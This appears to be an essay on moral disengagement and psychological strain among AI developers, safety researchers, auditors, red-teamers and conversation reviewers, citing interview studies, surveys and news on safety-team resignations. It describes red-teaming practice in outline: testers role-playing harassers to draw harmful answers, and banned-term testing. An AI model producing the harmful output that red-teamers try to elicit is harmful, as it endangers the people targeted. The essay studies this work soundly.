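Engineers assemble software from modules, self-contained parts they can use without knowing how each one works inside. This encourages them to see responsibility as partly someone else's. One engineer who made general-purpose tools compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, which a customer uses to make gun barrels. Another had built translation demonstrations from open-source parts. He didn't take full responsibility for the framework he used, expected the next engineer to know about bias, and placed final responsibility on the client. A third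 led technical work on virtual reality software for defence clients. His company's program managers dealt with customers, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

Each of these men could name someone better placed to act. If the client in turn assumes the supplier has tested the translation system for bias, nobody tests it.

Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, Dennis Thompson's term for cases where so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody seems answerable for it. The problem lies in how organisations divide work and can exist even if everyone involved has an active conscience. Diffusion of responsibility, in Bandura's sense, happens when a person uses that division to stop blaming herself.

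The number of people who worked on a system is a poor guide to how much each can be excused for the harm it causes. Suppose forty engineers each write one part of a system that later hurts people. If the system cannot run without every part, any one of them could have stopped it by refusing, so dividing the work increased the number of people who could have prevented the harm. If the company can download a replacement for any part in an afternoon, no single refusal would have stopped the system. Being one of forty is a much better excuse in the second case, though an engineer who knew of a danger could still have told the other 39.

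Widder and Nafus write that the translation engineer's remarks "felt like statements of fact, not attempts to be exculpatory". He began the interview by apologising that his simple project had little to offer a study of ethics. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a poor description of his case, because it is a way of switching off self-blame and he doesn't seem to have had any. Moral disengagement fits the virtual reality lead better. He was relieved to be kept away from customers, and Bandura's distortion of consequences includes avoiding knowledge of harm.

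Participants also tended to describe their own choices in the passive voice, as in "the data input was taken from official available sources". Bandura treats such phrasing as a form of euphemism because it hides who acted. But engineers learn to write reports that way, so the phrasing may only be habit.

In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the researchers explain that modularity makes it harder to know where data came from or how customers will use a product, and so harder to feel responsible. They doubt longer checklists will help, because checklists assume an engineer can see the whole system. They prefer what the anthropologist Lucy Suchman calls located accountability, in which people answer for what they can see from their own position and for their dealings with those next to them. The translation engineer, for example, could have tested his demonstration for bias and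 told the next engineer what he found, even though he could not foresee its every use.

Later work describes the same difficulty both between companies and within them. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in AI supply chains, where poor records make it hard to find out who could repair a fault. According to *No One to Blame* (2026), sharing responsibility among teams and levels of management can have the same effect within one organisation. A company that builds everything itself, as Marta's might, can therefore still have this problem.

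### Hiding behind a professional role

A developer can also say that a decision isn't hers to make, even when few people are involved. Griffin asked 37 developers about this in interviews between February and October 2022. Seventeen said they could pause a project or withdraw a component while someone investigated a possible harm, 13 said they could only take the matter to a manager, and seven said they did not have the authority. Developers may therefore have more power to stop a harmful product than the ethics staff who examine it, at least before release. But 18 thought developers in their position should only be able to raise the issue, while 16 thought they should have the power to act on it.

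In *Excuses, excuses* (2025), Griffin, Green and Welie argue that developers' current position is morally unjustifiable. Developers are central to the AI business, but hardly anyone treats them as moral agents, so they can avoid thinking about their responsibilities. The three draw on Arthur Applbaum's work on adversary roles, such as a lawyer's, and on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's account of moral agency. Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame* summarises their replies to four excuses.

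The first excuse is that developers are responsible only for the uses they intend. Griffin and her colleagues reply that someone who foresees misuse must at least design against it. Other developers plead ignorance, but the researchers reply that the people who select and organise the data are best placed to anticipate misuse. Others say the company compelled them, but these developers still choose settings and thresholds. The last excuse is that harms such as bias and job losses are inevitable, but the researchers think this makes reducing them more important.

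The excuse of compulsion fits Bandura's displacement of responsibility well, because a superior does give the order. The excuse about intention fits less well, because it shifts responsibility to users. Ignorance counts as distortion of consequences only if the developer has avoided finding out, and inevitability counts as moral justification only if the speaker also presents the result as progress. The reply to the ignorance excuse is the weakest of the four, because in a modular supply chain someone who knows a dataset thoroughly may have no idea who will buy the finished system.

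The strongest defence of role-based duties compares AI development to a court. A defence lawyer can rightly argue for a client she believes is guilty because a prosecutor argues the other side, a judge enforces the rules and a jury decides. The court is more likely to reach a just result if each does a limited job than if each follows a private view of what the defendant deserves. Similarly, in AI, engineers build systems, evaluators test them, executives weigh risks and legislators set limits. An engineer who overrides the others has no mandate from the public, may know little about law or medicine, and may be wrong. Sam, a data scientist interviewed by Hagtvedt and colleagues, said that society, not AI scientists, must decide who is to blame when a self-driving car crashes. On the role-based view, an engineer who leaves such questions to others is showing proper restraint.

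This is a good argument, but it depends on someone else deciding the question and knowing what the engineer knows. A court provides for both, but AI companies often don't. A robotics developer told Griffin and colleagues that while you are building a system "nobody is going to ask you how ethical issues were considered". Nine of the 40 developers they interviewed said they had nowhere to take an ethical dilemma, and none had consulted an ethics code or would do so.

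*An AI ethics 'David and Goliath'* (Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2022) summarises an earlier study by Orr and Davis that found a similar gap. The 21 AI practitioners in that study thought that policymakers and organisations should decide what is ethical. They were sure that their own employers had high standards and knew that they had ethics codes, but couldn't describe what was in the codes.

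Another difficulty with the defence is that some moral decisions are part of the technical job. One developer interviewed by Nichol and colleagues explained that whoever builds a program for judging insurance claims has to choose how strict it should be, and that the people who ordered it often don't understand the choice. In an invented example, a program judges 1,000 claims, of which 900 are valid and 100 are not. On its lenient setting, it refuses 10 valid claims and pays 40 invalid ones. On its strict setting, it refuses 40 valid claims and pays 10 invalid ones. Both settings make 50 mistakes, so both are 95 percent accurate, but the strict one wrongly refuses 30 more people to stop 30 more improper payments. Whoever picks the setting is therefore deciding how much worse it is to refuse a sick person than to pay an invalid claim.

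An engineer can't leave that decision to her manager if the manager doesn't know it exists, but she can explain the two settings and ask which one the company wants. So she can still defend leaving a moral decision to others, provided she has told them what it involves and has reason to think they will make it. The health-care developer who raised a worry with the company and relied on federal law may well have met that standard, but the virtual reality lead who was glad to avoid customers did not.

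In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, Griffin agrees that legal responsibility should rest with the companies that deploy AI or with their chief executives, but she expects developers to account for their choices. She says that when developers object to a request, some quit, while others do the work badly on purpose or claim that it isn't technically feasible. A developer who secretly sabotages a request because she thinks it unethical is still acting on her conscience, though an employer who saw only the bad code might think she had lost interest in the job.

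*Excuses, excuses* also puts some of the blame on employers. Following MacIntyre, it holds that moral agents need to see themselves as more than their roles, peers who can question their choices, and a workplace where they can act on the answers. Many developers do see themselves as more than their roles but lack such peers and workplaces. Employers who provided both might reduce burnout as well as excuses, though none of these studies measured burnout.

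Written guidelines may not make it clear who is responsible. In a talk for iHub (2026), a research centre at Radboud University in the Netherlands, Griffin set out to show that people who write AI ethics guidelines hide developers' agency too. *Hidden Agents, Explicit Obligations* examined the grammar of 87 such guidelines to see whom they present as the moral agent. If a rule is worded as "systems should be fair", every reader can assume that someone else will make them fair.

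### Whether safety staff would be different

Nobody appears to have studied moral disengagement among AI safety staff. Malone-Gawu's dissertation on ethical fatigue comes closest, but it did not focus on ethics or safety teams.

Results from developers may not apply to safety researchers, partly because the two groups have different harms in mind. When asked about "AI safety" in interviews for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), people who build AI-based software talked about false answers, privacy leaks, bias and unreliability in their own products. A safety researcher might think first of a model that helps someone make a weapon, a harm that can't be excused by saying "the clinician makes the final decision".

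Safety staff could be more prone to moral disengagement than engineers because their job description already gives them a worthy purpose for building a powerful model. A safety researcher who has doubts can tell herself that the model is safer because she worked on it. This may be true, but it can also keep her from asking whether her presence reassures customers and regulators who ought to be worried. She can also tell herself that once she has submitted a report, the release is formally somebody else's decision. If she owns shares in the company, she has a financial reason not to press her concerns further.

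There are equally good reasons to expect less moral disengagement among safety staff. Many chose the work because they were concerned, and employers presumably look for that concern. Adam, one of the developers interviewed by Hagtvedt and colleagues, moved into AI safety after years of growing unease about what people might do with his algorithms. The work should also make harm hard to ignore, because testers spend their days looking for it and writing it down. Marta measured a danger for two months, so she cannot easily persuade herself that it is imaginary, and she cannot say that it is not her job.

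Concern at the time of hiring may not last, though. Researchers can get used to their reports going unanswered, and if the most troubled people resign, those who remain will be calmer on average than the people the company recruited.

Safety staff may also make different excuses from engineers, even if they don't make more. They could score lower on distortion of consequences and diffusion of responsibility but higher on moral justification and displacement of responsibility. A single total score could hide this difference, so a useful study would measure each mechanism with several questions and report a separate score for each. It would also compare safety staff with engineers at the same company, using questions about the same release.

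The role defence applies to Marta as well. After her first report went unanswered, she could reasonably suppose that someone had read it, weighed the danger and decided to go ahead. After the fifth, she has good reason to doubt that anyone is reading her reports and weighing the dangers, so "I reported it" no longer shows that someone competent is making the decision. She may have no better option than to write a sixth, and the director who leaves it unopened deserves far more of the blame. But researchers studying moral disengagement among safety staff should ask what those staff did after their reports went unanswered.

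## Auditors, model evaluators and harmful-content reviewers

Marta at least works for the company whose model she tests. An outside auditor can't start until the company gives her access, and the company may also decide what she can examine, how long she has and whom she may tell. Red-teamers and people who review users' conversations may have to read or imagine abuse, violence and suicide, and this can make them ill even if somebody fixes every fault they report.

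### Access, time and the power to say no

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that AI developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe the models risk losing that access or receiving legal threats. It cites several surveys of the field, including a 2022 survey by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, as evidence that auditors lack shared standards, tools and protections.

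Evaluators' access to models can change quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because it feared that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The UK's AI Security Institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute released its findings six days after the announcement and that security experts cited them widely. But City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, citing a *Financial Times* report from that September, says the institute got no access to a later version, Claude Mythos 5.1, before its release. Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, told an interviewer that companies can't be left to "mark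 their own homework", but a developer that can withhold its model still chooses who tests it.

Auditors in some other fields have far better access to the systems they audit. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems with several connected parts, cites a shared inspection programme for medical devices that gives regulators full access. Nearly 75 percent of the AI audits in the review were internal, perhaps because employees already had the access they needed. If so, the auditors best placed to find a fault are often employees, whom the company can overrule more easily than outside auditors.

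Outside auditors depend on the company in other ways. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns that companies have compromised auditors by choosing, paying or employing them, and have kept findings behind non-disclosure agreements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. The company can also dispute an auditor's findings, since people disagree about who counts as a legitimate auditor and which measure of fairness suits a given case. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists both disagreements as obstacles, alongside restricted data.

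Short testing periods limit what even a careful auditor can conclude. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in a share p of conversations. The chance that n independent test conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. An auditor who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. If she has time for only 300, she can say only that it is below 1 percent. On a service with a million conversations a day, that raises the upper limit on dangerous answers from 1,000 a day to 10,000. These limits assume that her tests resemble what users really do, which is doubtful. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) notes that more computing power also lets auditors test more widely and report with greater confidence. Four of the ten experts on AI evaluation interviewed for *Audit Cards*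 (2025) indicated that evaluators would welcome guidance in advance about how long an audit should take.

An evaluator with good access and plenty of time may still have no power to stop a release. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. Eleven described tests that began only after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before public release. By then, a serious finding means expensive changes and delay. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the testers should let the defending team win to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team found that it could interrupt the core functions of weather prediction software. The defenders could not fix the flaw, and the furious managers ordered the testers to stop.

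The imbalance sometimes showed in the staffing. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. But five of the 17 interviewees were university researchers, and some could take their findings directly to regulators.

Even when an evaluation report leaves the company, policymakers may not read it, so an evaluator who hoped to inform the government may mostly inform other evaluators. *Audit Cards* reports that auditors currently use evaluation reports more than policymakers do, partly because the reports are written for a technical audience.

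### Audits as reassurance

Some testers worry less about being ignored than about the company using their work to make an unsafe product look safe. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, note that companies often advertise new products as having been red-teamed, while critics call the practice "security theater". They add that nobody knows how many of the problems that red-teamers find are fixed. All four work at Microsoft, which has its own red teams, though their essay uses no internal information.

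The interviews in China partly support the critics. One outside expert tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand banned terms. A tester can do this perfectly without learning whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice in ordinary words. An engineer at an online retailer told Ren and colleagues that her company did not want to be the least compliant on AI safety, but "we'll aim to be the second least". In Bandura's terms this is advantageous comparison, although she was describing the company's strategy and may not have been excusing herself.

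An audit could make a product safer for each user but increase the total harm by attracting more users. Suppose a product has 1,000 users and harms 5 percent of them, or 50 people. An audit leads to repairs that cut the rate to 4 percent, but the auditor's approval also attracts 500 new users, so the product now harms 60 people.

The audit's effect depends on what the new users would have done without it. If they would have chosen a rival's untested product that harms 6 percent of its users, 30 of them would have been harmed, for a total of 80 injuries without the audit. In that case the audit prevented 20 injuries, and the reassurance it gave was useful. An auditor who wants to know whether she is helping needs to find out whether the company made repairs, what it told the public, and what people would have used instead. She can check the first two if the company lets her test again.

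Some laws require audits. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* mentions that New York City has required independent audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and that the European Union requires annual audits of platforms with more than 45 million users. Such laws give auditors some work and perhaps some data, but a law can require an audit without specifying what the company must do about a bad result.

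Research on auditors mostly concerns their methods, access and independence, so it gives good reasons why they might doubt that their work makes a difference but doesn't estimate how many do. Some auditors presumably enjoy the work and, like some ethics staff, consider an accurate report a success.

### Stress at the UK AI Security Institute

On September 22, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that several staff at the AI Security Institute had taken leave or had professional counselling because of psychological difficulties. Four people told the newspaper that the causes were pressure from intensive testing before successive model releases and alarm that AI was spreading and improving faster than the staff had expected. 이 (2026) summarised the report for the Korean newspaper ETNews in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?").

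Four sources are good evidence that some staff went on leave or into counselling. The newspaper knows who the sources are, even though its readers don't, and people are unlikely to be mistaken about a colleague's absence. They can much more easily be wrong about the reasons for it. A colleague may be repeating what the absent person told her, what someone else guessed, or what she herself finds stressful about the job. Four people can also agree because they have discussed it with one another. People who talk to journalists about their colleagues' health probably want something to change, which doesn't make them wrong but may affect which causes they emphasise.

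Such a report also cannot establish a rate. "Several" people on leave would be alarming in a team of 15 but possibly ordinary in an organisation of several hundred. Counselling is particularly hard to interpret, because staff may use it more where managers encourage it. Low use can mislead too. Gillespie and colleagues describe a public red-teaming event where nobody used the on-call therapists, which the organisers mistook for a sign that the event was safe.

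The two causes the sources gave should produce different patterns. If the schedule is the cause, exhaustion should rise before each release and fall afterwards, as Marta's did. Alarm at AI's progress wouldn't end with the tests and might get worse after them, since the evaluators would have just seen what the new model could do. The institute could compare its staff's sick leave with its testing calendar and with absence elsewhere in government. It would need to ask staff about alarm directly, preferably in a survey whose answers managers couldn't trace to individuals.

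Lack of influence may also have contributed, though it isn't among the causes ETNews reports. Losing early access to a model would spare evaluators a rushed test but would show them how little control they had. Their position has also become a political question. The following month, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. However, evaluators whose findings on Mythos circulated widely in April had better evidence than most that people were paying attention to their work.

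### Reading users' conversations

A tiny team at OpenAI has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. The investigation opens with the experience of Sarah, who used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

When software flags more conversations than reviewers can read, the backlog grows every day. If it flags 1,000 a day and the team can read 800, 6,000 will be unread after 30 days. If the team reads them in order, a new one will then wait seven and a half days, and after 60 days it will wait 15. A reviewer may open a conversation with someone in danger and know that it is probably too late to help. The team could reach some people in time by reading the newest conversations first, but it would never get to many of the others.

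These conversations are distressing to read. Real people wrote them, so reviewers who learn the details of their abuse or suicide attempts are exposed to the kind of material that can cause secondary trauma. The delay also makes reviewers feel helpless, because they can't reassure themselves that they helped.

### The strain of red-teaming

A red-teamer writes the user's half of the conversation. Gillespie and colleagues explain that she may have to play a harasser, a racist or a terrorist, invent what that person would try, and then judge how harmful the model's answer is. She succeeds by getting a more harmful answer, and one red-teamer said, "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work."

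Much of the direct evidence comes from *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 67 people and interviewed 22 in the summer of 2023. The participants moderated content, labelled data or did red-teaming, and many did more than one. Only nine survey respondents and seven interviewees were red-teamers. One interviewee had to read white supremacist blogs, learn how people there used language, and report back to the team. The researchers observed that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves.

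They call this moral injury, though some of it may be milder and pass sooner. When they later presented their findings to 14 content workers, moral injury was among the three problems, out of 11, that participants agreed with least. But most of the group were moderators, designers and data annotators, and only one was a volunteer AI tester, so the result is little evidence about people who have to act out a malicious role.

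One red-teamer found it easier to work from a prepared list of prompts, because they could think, "okay, I didn't come up with this". This relief resembles what Bandura called displacement of responsibility. It seems harmless here, because nobody's safety depends on the tester's self-restraint and the test is meant to protect people.

Sleep was fair to good on average in the survey, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. Poorer sleep correlated with hours worked on such content without a break (0.43, or about 18 percent of the variation in sleep) and with weekly hours (0.36). Because people were surveyed only once, these correlations may also reflect differences in how people who sleep badly work. Red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on this material, whereas 61 percent of the whole sample spent 30 to 40.

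Reported support differed between the two interview studies. All of Zhang and colleagues' survey respondents said they had access to professional help such as therapy, although only five of the nine red-teamers had used it, and one interviewee said well-being sessions were "not for vendors". Most companies in the Chinese study offered no formal psychological support. One tester said staff had to look after their own mental health, and another felt partly responsible for the harm to colleagues who had to see the same material. Zhang and colleagues recruited through technology companies and their contractors, and companies willing to pass on an invitation to a well-being study are probably better employers than average.

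The work can also fall on people with little power to refuse it. A woman told Ren and colleagues that men at her company had complained about testing for AI-generated pornography and moved to other work or left, until women were doing all of it. Only two of the 17 interviewees were women, too few to infer a national pattern from her account. A red-teamer in the other study wanted a diverse team, because "a team full of white guys" would miss things, but worried about the long-term effect on people who repeatedly read insults about their own group. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) raises the same concern about who benefits when companies include such testers, and notes that psychological research on red-teamers is limited.

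### How similar red-teamers are to content moderators

With so little research on red-teamers, many writers rely on studies of content moderators, who review posts and images for social media and other platforms. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) provide the best recent figures in *I've Seen Enough*. They surveyed 166 moderators recruited in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, and gave diagnostic interviews to another 45 people in the United States, some of whom were data labellers or technical support workers who didn't expect to see much graphic content.

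In both samples, about 26 percent of moderators scored above the threshold for probable post-traumatic stress disorder, and 42 to 49 percent scored above the threshold for depression. In the American sample, interviewers rated moderators' post-traumatic symptoms 1.5 standard deviations higher than the comparison group's. If the scores follow a normal curve, the average moderator had worse symptoms than about 93 percent of the comparison workers.

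Moderators were also 8.22 times as likely to have a current mood disorder. The published percentages and ratios are consistent with a sample of 19 moderators and 26 comparison workers. If those were the group sizes, the ratio compares about six moderators with one comparison worker, and its 95 percent interval runs from roughly 1 to 63. The moderators are very likely worse off, but these figures don't establish how much worse.

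Negative thoughts, other stress and a habit of avoiding problems predicted worse symptoms, so hours of exposure were not the whole explanation. Moderators who thought well-being mattered less at their workplace were more depressed, although depression may have made them see their workplace more negatively. Earlier studies that Gauthier and colleagues cite found more distress among moderators with more exposure, so both the amount of material and how the company treats moderators probably matter.

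Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red-teamers face an additional danger because they help create the material. They compare red-teamers with actors, some of whom have had nightmares about their characters' traumas or confused a character's thoughts with their own, and with war photographers, who have to document what disturbs them. Their argument is based on comparisons with other occupations, and the paper contains no new data on red-teamers.

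Pendse and colleagues also compare red-teamers to soldiers, but a soldier who has killed someone has a reason for guilt that no red-teamer has, because a model can't suffer. In response to this objection, they point to a virtual-reality version of Milgram's obedience experiment, in which volunteers showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman they knew wasn't real. The effect was weaker when she communicated only in text, as most chatbots do. The experiment makes temporary distress from red-teaming believable, but it lasted only a few minutes and can't show that red-teaming causes lasting illness.

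By contrast, Anthropic measured the well-being of its early red-teamers and found that they felt positive about the tasks. Gillespie and colleagues describe them as several hundred untrained crowdworkers, so the testers may have had little in common with someone who works on child safety every week.

The difference between real and generated material could also affect diagnosis. The American diagnostic manual's first requirement for post-traumatic stress disorder can be met by repeated exposure at work to details of traumatic events, including through pictures and video. A scene invented by a model isn't a real event, so a red-teamer might have the same nightmares as a content moderator and still not meet this requirement, unless she had also studied real cases to prepare her tests. An employer that waits for a diagnosis before offering help could therefore leave her without support.

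### Exposure and lack of influence

Suppose Marta's company hires Tomás by the hour to test how the model handles child abuse. Engineers tell him within days that they have fixed the problems he found. He knows his work matters, but he sleeps badly and has started to avoid his sister's children. Marta hasn't read anything disturbing for months and sleeps well, but she can't name anything her reports have changed.

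Tomás needs less contact with the material and perhaps treatment. He already gets an answer to every report, so guaranteeing one would not help with his nightmares. Marta does need a guaranteed answer, or some authority over the release. A shorter working day would still leave her wondering who had read her report. If the company offers both of them the same counselling, it may help Tomás while treating Marta's accurate complaint as a symptom.

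The two problems can also affect each other. Some of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees kept going by learning how many children they had helped to save or how an investigation was progressing, but this information was often too sensitive to share. The lack of such news was among the six problems that drew the most agreement from participants in the later workshops. Pendse and colleagues suggest telling red-teamers which safety features came from their work. That would probably make looking at the material easier to bear, but a company could also use the news to persuade tired people to continue.

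A company could measure the separate effects of exposure and helplessness by randomly assigning some testers fewer hours with harmful content and others a guaranteed written reply to every finding. Fewer hours should reduce intrusive images, and replies should raise efficacy scores. If replies also improved sleep, helplessness would have been part of what kept testers awake.

Automation might reduce exposure, but Pendse and colleagues expect it to leave human testers with the stranger and more disturbing cases that machines can't handle. The tradeoff is harder for OpenAI's reviewers, because hiring more of them would let the team reach people in danger sooner but would also mean that more employees spent their days reading those people's conversations.

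## Therapists' observations, personal accounts and public resignations

A therapist who talked with Tomás and Marta for an hour would probably hear about his nightmares and her unanswered reports, neither of which the standard burnout inventory covers. Therapists, their clients and employees who resign publicly can explain what the distress is about. But therapists meet only people who ask for help, and most people who leave a job don't publish their reasons.

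### Six patterns among one therapist's clients

Igor Ivanov is a psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety. In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* (2023), he describes six patterns and gives an example of each, with the person's details changed. Several involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can.

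Alex, an engineer at a company working to combat ageing, believes AGI will either destroy humanity or create a utopia in which nobody ages. His job seems pointless to him either way, so he quits, and he wonders whether to bother exercising or flossing. His doubt goes further than Marta's belief that her company ignores her findings, because he thinks AGI will make nearly everyone's work irrelevant.

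Bella feels she has no control. Nobody can tell her whether AGI will arrive in one year or five, or whether anyone will know how to make it safe. Her therapist treats her fear as irrational, which makes her more anxious because even a professional doesn't seem to understand her.

Chang feels alienated. He studies the inner workings of AI models at an AI company, constantly follows the subject online, and has a paperclip tattoo, a reference to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI turns the world into paperclips. He lives far from the main centres of AI safety research and has nobody nearby to discuss it with. When he talked about his work at his aunt's birthday party, his family were mildly curious, but he felt they didn't get it.

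Dmitry, an undergraduate, burned out after constantly thinking about AI safety or working on it. At first he didn't understand what had happened. He then became depressed because he couldn't work on the problem he cared about most, so a clinician would find it hard to treat his burnout and depression as separate conditions.

Ezra, a recent graduate, doubts that he is good enough. Every organisation he applies to rejects him, and he is sad to take a job outside AI safety to pay his bills. Ivanov links this to impostor syndrome, but when dozens of talented people apply for each job, employers reject most of the good candidates too. Ezra may therefore be right that he is unlikely to be hired, even if he underestimates his ability.

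Francesca, an academic computer scientist, finds the arguments for existential risk convincing, but many leading scientists don't, and she wonders whether she is overreacting. Ivanov attributes her doubt partly to social pressure. Her doubt may also be sensible, since disagreement from experts is a reason to check her reasoning.

Only Chang clearly has a job in AI safety, and only Dmitry is burned out. The patterns therefore describe people drawn to the field at least as much as its staff. A reader with no involvement in AI safety commented that they had all six problems. Ivanov replied that the problems were not unique to the field but were much more common among his AI safety clients than among his other clients.

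That difference could arise from who chooses him as a therapist. Suppose that in a field of 1,000 people, 250 have some psychological difficulty, and for 50 of them it is dread about AI. Those 50 have more reason to choose a therapist who understands AI safety, because any therapist can help with insomnia or a divorce. If 20 of them go to him but only 10 of the other 200 do, two thirds of his clients from the field will have dread about AI, compared with one in twenty people in the field as a whole. Ivanov's post ends with an offer of help to people who feel that AGI has made life meaningless, so some selection of this kind is likely, though his description of the dread could still be accurate.

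### A lasting state of emergency

Before she interviewed Greenberg for 80,000 Hours about his survey, Luisa Rodriguez spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risk. They told her that some clients feel a kind of high when they first learn about these risks. Rodriguez had felt it too, and Greenberg thinks it is common because people like having special knowledge that matters to the fate of the world.

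After that, the therapists said, many clients enter a chronic, low-grade state of emergency. They are always on alert, check the news and social media compulsively, and feel that they can't slow down while humanity is in danger. Over the years the stress can turn into burnout, often in cycles in which people work as hard as they can, neglect themselves, and crash. One respondent to Greenberg's survey described swinging between frantic work and being "deeply burnt out and procrastinating". A single questionnaire will record only the phase such a person is in at the time.

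Greenberg explained why checking the news doesn't make people less afraid, even though exposure to something frightening usually does. A friend of his flies regularly but remains terrified of flying. Before each trip, the friend checks the weather repeatedly and cancels if it looks doubtful. When he lands safely, he learns that flying is safe for someone who checks the weather constantly, so he keeps checking. A safety researcher who reads every AI headline may likewise come to feel that their vigilance keeps disaster away.

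Flying is safe, though, and these clients believe AI isn't. Rodriguez raised this objection herself and answered that reading every update doesn't make anyone safer. Greenberg guessed that at least 97 percent of the time, a worrying article only reminds people of a danger they already knew about. For someone like Marta, whose job requires her to follow new models, he would suggest a few trusted sources and no scrolling in between.

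The clients' beliefs also complicate a standard exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy, in which the therapist asks an anxious person to weigh the evidence for a fear. This can help someone who assumes from an unanswered message that a friend dislikes her, but people who study AI risk for a living have usually weighed the evidence already and concluded that the danger is real. That may be what went wrong between Bella and her therapist. A coach who works with people in AI safety, and who acknowledges a professional interest in the matter, has heard clients complain that friends either need a 20-minute explanation or go straight to reassurance.

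The therapists' account fits the survey, in which trouble switching off was the most common difficulty. But it comes from two or so unnamed clinicians, and the interviewer who summarised it already had the survey results. It also doesn't show how common this state is.

Rodriguez said she had always believed that she worked hard purely to have an impact, but on reflection she realised that she also wanted people to admire her and her manager to think well of her. If that is common, some of the guilt people feel about resting comes from competition for approval, and progress on AI safety would not relieve it. Respondents who ticked "guilt" in Greenberg's survey could have felt guilty for this reason or because they worried about having less impact.

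### People at the edge of the field

Newcomers can face all this strain without a salary or colleagues who understand it. In *Mental health on the (AI) periphery*, makataomu describes repeatedly mistaking signs of poor mental health for failures of discipline and productivity. The writer is early in their career and trying to enter the field from a region with little access to its networks. The post appeared on November 30, 2026, on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish.

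Someone who thinks they are merely undisciplined probably won't tick "burnout" on a survey, so the survey could miss them. The author also reports depressive feelings and suicidal thoughts over many years, so AI safety is unlikely to have been the original cause. But it may have given the author a reason to wait, since they put off writing the post for about six months, partly because they expected powerful AI to arrive soon. This resembles Alex's belief that nothing else is worth doing, applied to the author's own health.

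A clinical psychologist who interviewed 14 newcomers to AI safety found that only two had a financially stable job in the field. Nearly half reported anxiety or depressive symptoms, from mild to debilitating, and several were unsure whether to have children. Others had no such anxiety. He had asked for people willing to discuss their problems, which presumably discouraged those who had none.

Some readers of Ivanov's post told similar stories. One had learned how serious the threat might be only after having a second child, and could not stop feeling responsible for what the children might suffer, despite recognising that the feeling was irrational. Another found AI safety less supportive than other technical fields and suspected that constant criticism wears people down. This reader said that anyone's work on the central problem is easy to attack because nobody has a good solution, whereas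 a doctoral student in an established subject can at least make a small contribution that others recognise.

Distress sometimes leads people to do more rather than withdraw. A volunteer for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, broke down in tears one evening at the thought of not doing enough. The volunteer then started a local group alone and handed out flyers despite severe social anxiety. Greenberg uses the borrowed term "dirty fuel" for this kind of motivation because guilt often gets people to work but may burn them out later. The volunteer doesn't mention burnout and may not have experienced it.

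### Leike, Kokotajlo and OpenAI's safety teams

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. When he left in May 2024, he wrote on X that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind", was sometimes short of computing power, and found its research harder and harder to do. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in paddo, *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026).

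Leike called leaving one of the hardest things he had ever done, but he did not report exhaustion or illness. In the job demands-resources model, a shortage of computing power is a lack of resources, which should lead to detachment from the work, but Leike went to Anthropic within weeks to continue the same kind of research. He seems to have still believed in the work after losing faith in his employer. Sam Altman replied, agreeing that OpenAI had a lot more to do and saying the company was committed to doing it.

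Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, had left OpenAI the month before. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He had joined in the hope that it would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable, but it had not. He refused to sign an exit agreement that restricted criticism of the company, even though he expected to lose his shares as a result. He said he thought the policy was unethical.

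In a message to colleagues, Kokotajlo also worried that "we are rushing forward regardless and rationalizing our actions". This is close to an insider's report of moral disengagement, and he included himself in it. But he didn't say which rationalisations he meant, so nobody can check whether they were excuses or arguments he had come to reject. Like Leike, he said nothing about his health. OpenAI responded to his criticisms by saying that it was proud of its safety record and that rigorous debate was crucial.

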